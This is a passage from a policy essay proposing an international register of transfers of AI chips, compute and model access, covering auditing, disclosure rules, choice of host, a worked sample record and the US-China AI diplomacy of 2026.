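Financial ties can weaken the comparison even if nobody intends to deceive. By July 2026, NVIDIA had committed $36 billion to cloud services from firms that buy its products, and these commitments shrink as the firms find other customers. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments linked to an Ohio campus where OpenAI will lease data centres equipped with NVIDIA hardware. Confirmation from a customer that relies on the supplier's money is weaker evidence than that from an independent buyer, so a register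 should record such ties.

State-owned firms raise the same difficulty. If Humain gave computing time to a Saudi ministry, the Saudi government would control both of the parties reporting the transfer. EITI partly addresses this by requiring countries to include payments to and from state-owned companies.

State ownership is less of an obstacle when the firm reports to a foreign government. Britain's 2023 reporting exercise included subsidiaries of CNOOC, which the Chinese state controls, and Equinor, in which Norway holds a majority. The British authorities recorded £446 million from CNOOC's subsidiary. But CNOOC was reporting ordinary taxes, and it might be much less forthcoming about a strategic transfer of compute.

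Governments can also direct firms that they don't own. A government that can make Anthropic suspend two models could equally order a firm not to file a report. A government may also profit from sales it is supposed to monitor. In August 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that American officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales of its H20 chip to China, although no regulation yet required this. Entries should therefore state who owns a firm, and whether a government ordered the transfer or earned money from it.

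### What outside auditors could check

AI firms have agreed to let outsiders examine some of their work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

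The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor.

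These auditors will examine safety controls rather than who received chips or model access. But an auditor inside a company could also compare a sample of its register entries with contracts, invoices and usage logs. This would be most useful for sales that the customer also wants to hide, because the seller still has to record the income. It would miss deals that the seller kept out of its books. Another limit is that Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud firms, were not among the six signatories.

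Auditors' independence is the weak point, since a firm that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same problem. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the accord has no equivalent body.

Glencore has undergone a more demanding check. Its settlements with the US Department of Justice required it to accept independent monitors, who started work in 2023. In their first review they read large numbers of documents, visited several sites, interviewed people and tested transactions. Few AI firms would volunteer for that much scrutiny of their sales, but a government could make it a condition of an export licence.

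## Designing an international register

No international body yet keeps a record of AI transfers. Most proposed registers would list what someone has built or owns, not what passed from one party to another.

Belfield comes closest to proposing a register of transfers. Under his plan, the makers, sellers and resellers of advanced chips would report each transfer to a registry set up by the United States and its allies. He thinks it could start with only six companies reporting: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The same governments would share aggregated information about large data centres and cloud jobs, so rented compute would appear only in aggregate. The registry would eventually support the import limits he plans under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new International AI Agency would shape the safeguards that importing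 states had to meet.

McKernon and colleagues propose national registries of models. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would report its size, training compute, hardware, security and test results to the government. Governments could fine developers a percentage of their turnover for failing to register. The entries would describe the model and its developer, but not the ministries or companies that receive access.

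| Proposal | What it would list | Host | Legal basis | Transfers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's chip registry | Advanced chips, from factory to destruction | The United States and its allies | Export controls, later a treaty | Chip sales; rentals only in aggregate |
| Model registries of McKernon and colleagues | Advanced models | National governments | National law | None |
| BIS's 2024 reporting proposal | Large training runs and computing clusters | US government | An executive order, since revoked | None |
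| The UN platform for funders | Upcoming funding commitments | United Nations | Voluntary | Promises, not deliveries |

### Voluntary or binding

A voluntary register could open quickly because no parliament would have to ratify it. Binding agreements take much longer. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. The Arms Trade Treaty also gives little reason to think a legal duty alone would produce more reports.

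The case for a legal duty to report is stronger for firms than for states. Many contracts let a supplier disclose what the law requires but forbid voluntary disclosure. A duty also applies to competitors, so no firm loses customers by being the only one to report. A sensible compromise is to let governments choose whether to join the register, but require those that do to make their firms report.

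Penalties are harder to design. Threatening to cut off access to chips, as in the Secure Chips Agreement, would be powerful, but an innocent mismatch in dates could then delay a hospital's servers. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that are also used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

A refundable deposit would be milder. The maker of a $30,000 chip could pay 5% of the price, or $1,500, and the register would repay $300 a year for five years to whoever was listed as the chip's holder. A data centre with 1,000 chips would collect $300,000 a year, but only if its entries were up to date. The scheme could start once a few chip makers agreed to it. It wouldn't stop smugglers, who can earn far more than $1,500 from a restricted chip.

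### Reports from firms or from governments

Firms have the invoices and usage logs, so having them report directly, rather than through governments, would be faster and introduce fewer errors. It would also let TSMC file its own report, since a UN body would have difficulty accepting one from Taiwan's government.

Unlike a register's staff, governments have the legal power to demand missing reports, check reports against customs data and punish false ones. But a government that collects the reports can remove an embarrassing deal before passing them to the register.

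Firms could avoid this by sending the same report to the register and their own government at the same time. The government could then add a correction or ask the register to restrict a field, but it couldn't delete the entry unnoticed. American law limits what BIS may release from its export files, but that probably wouldn't prevent a supplier from sending the register its own copy.

### What the public sees

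Immediate publication lets outsiders correct mistakes, as SIPRI did with the American report on Egypt's F-16s, but it also exposes customers and plans. Publishing after a year would protect plans better than locations, because a data centre will usually still be at the same address. Aggregate figures protect customers in large markets but can identify the only big buyer in a small country. Outsiders can't correct reports that only members see, such as the Wassenaar notifications.

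None of these options suits every field, so the register should have a separate disclosure rule for each field. It could publish the parties, quantities and terms of a gift immediately, since the giver has usually announced it already, and those of a commercial sale after a year. It could keep prices, exact addresses and serial numbers restricted to its staff, the two parties and their governments.

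### Choosing a host

The UN has nearly universal membership, and poorer countries would have a vote on the register's rules. But the UN's arms register shows how little such a scheme can achieve when most states don't report. The OECD has better systems for checking data, but its aid statistics depend on rich donors, and China and India don't report their aid to it.

A new treaty body could have inspectors and a mandate written for AI, but creating one might take a decade. A club of supplier states could start soonest because its members license most of the chips, but recipients would have little say over the record of what they had received.

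The best starting point is probably a body that any state can join, where recipients vote on equal terms and an existing organisation provides the staff. The OECD already hosts a similar forum on tax transparency, with more than 160 members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates. A forum for compute could use the OECD's statisticians without limiting membership to rich countries.

### A sample record

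Suppose an American cloud firm promises Kenya's health ministry free use of 1,000 H100s in a data centre in South Africa for 30 days. The example deliberately includes a mismatch in the number of chip-hours.

| Field | Cloud firm's entry | Ministry's entry | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference number | 2027-0418 | 2027-0418 | Public |
| Giver and ultimate parent | The firm; no separate parent | Same | Public |
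| Recipient | Kenya's health ministry | Same | Public |
| Who bears the cost | The firm | Same | Public |
| Owner, host, operator, user | United States, South Africa, United States, Kenya | Same | Public |
| What changed | Use, through a free loan | Same | Public |
| Purpose | Training a model to read X-rays | Same | Public |
| Commitment | 720,000 chip-hours, 15 January 2027 | Same | Public |
| Start and end | 1–30 March 2027 | Same | Public |
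| Chips | 1,000 H100s in one cluster | 1,000 until 20 March, then 800 | Public |
| Chip-hours provided | 720,000 | 672,000 | Public |
| Chip-hours used | 410,000 | 410,000 | Public |
| Price paid by the ministry | $0 | $0 | Public |
| Market value | $2.03 million, at $2.82 an hour | Not required | Public |
| Cost to the firm | $1.08 million | Not required | Restricted |
| Conditions | Firm's own cloud only | Same | Public |
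| Who can end the service | The firm, or the US government by order | Same | Public |
| Individual users | Not known | 14 named engineers | Restricted |
| Site address | Full address | Not known | Restricted |
| Serial numbers | List of 1,000 | Not known | Restricted |
| Evidence | Service log | Daily log of available chips | Restricted |

The two entries share a reference number, so the register's software can pair them automatically. It finds a gap of 48,000 chip-hours, which exceeds the 2% tolerance of 14,400 hours. The software marks the record "disputed", and staff ask both sides for their logs.

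The ministry's log shows 200 chips disappearing from its account at midnight on 20 March. The firm's log shows that it gave those chips to a paying customer for the last ten days:

200 chips × 10 days × 24 hours = 48,000 chip-hours

The firm reported what it had reserved for the ministry instead of what it provided. It corrects its figure to 672,000 hours, or 93% of the promise, and the market value falls to $1.90 million. Its cost estimate, based on $1.50 an hour, falls to $1.01 million. The record's status changes to "confirmed after correction", but the original figures stay visible so that readers can see which givers' reports often need correcting.

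If the ministry had kept no log, staff could have searched the serial numbers for chips that appeared in two transfers at once. This search would work only if the register also included the paying customer's rental. Otherwise, staff should mark the firm's figure as unconfirmed.

### Objections and replies

A register might help attackers and rival governments find valuable computing sites. The public fields in the sample record show that 1,000 chips somewhere in South Africa ran work for a Kenyan ministry in March, which would be of little use to an attacker. Many large data centres are also easy to find through planning records and company announcements. The IAEA publishes the locations of power reactors, which are far more dangerous targets.

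The restricted fields are a greater concern, because a single theft could expose sites in dozens of countries. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can compromise sensitive information and concentrate power, and they would limit it to operations involving thousands of chips. The parties could also keep the serial numbers and addresses themselves and give the register only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. In a dispute, staff could request the file and use the fingerprint to check that it hadn't been changed, but they could no longer search every list for a chip that appeared twice. Fingerprinting each serial number separately would allow that search, but a thief could then guess serial numbers and confirm them by matching their fingerprints.

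Some governments will keep military clusters out of the register whatever the rules are. A declared exemption would be better than a false entry, because analysts would at least know that the country's total was incomplete.

A reporting threshold could reduce the burden on small states and firms by exempting most small grants. For instance, the register might require reports only when a giver provides the same ultimate parent with more than 100,000 H100-hours in a year. Twelve H100s running all year would exceed that, as would 1,050 running for four days.

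McKernon and colleagues want their model registries to rely mainly on information that developers already have, and a transfer register should do the same. The giver could also fill in most of the recipient's form, but should leave the delivered quantity blank. An overworked official might approve a pre-filled number without checking it, and the two matching reports would then look like independent confirmation of the quantity.

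The most serious practical objection is that the largest suppliers might stay out. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and China may not want to disclose where its companies rent chips. If neither the United States nor China joined, the register could not measure global shares of compute or show which country was building up capability fastest, and countries that reported honestly might appear to be building the most.

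Recipients could still report what they had received from suppliers that had not joined. If 30 recipient states joined and together reported importing 500,000 GPUs, that figure would be a minimum for those states, even if no American company filed anything. If the chip makers published total foreign sales of 2 million GPUs, outsiders would know that about 1.5 million had gone to non-members or were missing from members' reports. Even a small register could let outsiders check publicly announced gifts and let a ministry see what terms other ministries had received from the same firm.

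The same information is relevant to the objection that a register would entrench dependence on large suppliers. Firms could use the register to advertise gifts that tie ministries to their clouds, and a format based on NVIDIA's chips might make other suppliers' products look unusual. Belfield accepts that critics could see his chip agreement as an unfair division between states, as they see the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Gulf states might resent limits on their access.

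A register that recorded the conditions attached to transfers, any off switches and later contracts would make dependence easier to see. If a ministry received 720,000 of its 800,000 chip-hours from one firm, anyone could calculate that the firm supplied 90% of its compute. That wouldn't give the ministry another supplier, but it might help the ministry argue for one. A register that also decided who may buy chips would be much more objectionable, because the largest suppliers' governments would probably write the rules. Reporting should therefore remain separate from permission to import.

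### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. China called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House preferred "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

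A register of routine reports could be useful alongside an incident channel for urgent messages. If AI agents attacked an American power company from rented servers in Malaysia, officials would need to know who owned, operated and used those servers before deciding whom to call.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This is a discouraging precedent for a register, which would need written definitions before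 anyone could compare reports.

The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published three days earlier, described it as upcoming, and it is unclear whether it took place. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Sharing those methods would transfer safety resources, so even this modest agenda could give the two governments something to record.

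Chips are a much harder subject. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the American restrictions of November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, but the report of his remarks gives no figures. Governments could check such claims against a shared record of deliveries, but Chinese officials would have good reason to fear that Washington would use it to tighten export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A register that only collected reports would require less of both governments than a treaty, but they would still have to trust its staff with commercial secrets.

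The UN offers a broader forum. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027. The Dialogue can't oblige anyone to report, but *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) says that more than 20 countries, including China, have agreed to contribute to the UN-supported network for AI capacity-building. Recording those contributions would be a suitable first trial of the register, because the givers want credit for them and the training and equipment involved are less sensitive than large chip sales.

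China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025. Its headquarters would likely be in Shanghai, and its aims include supporting developing countries. It could plausibly record Chinese gifts of training, models and compute, but American firms would be unlikely to send it their customer data. Two competing records could realistically emerge, and governments could prepare by agreeing on field definitions and reference numbers before they agree on a host. A Kenyan ministry with American chips and Chinese training could then report both in the same format, whichever body received the forms.
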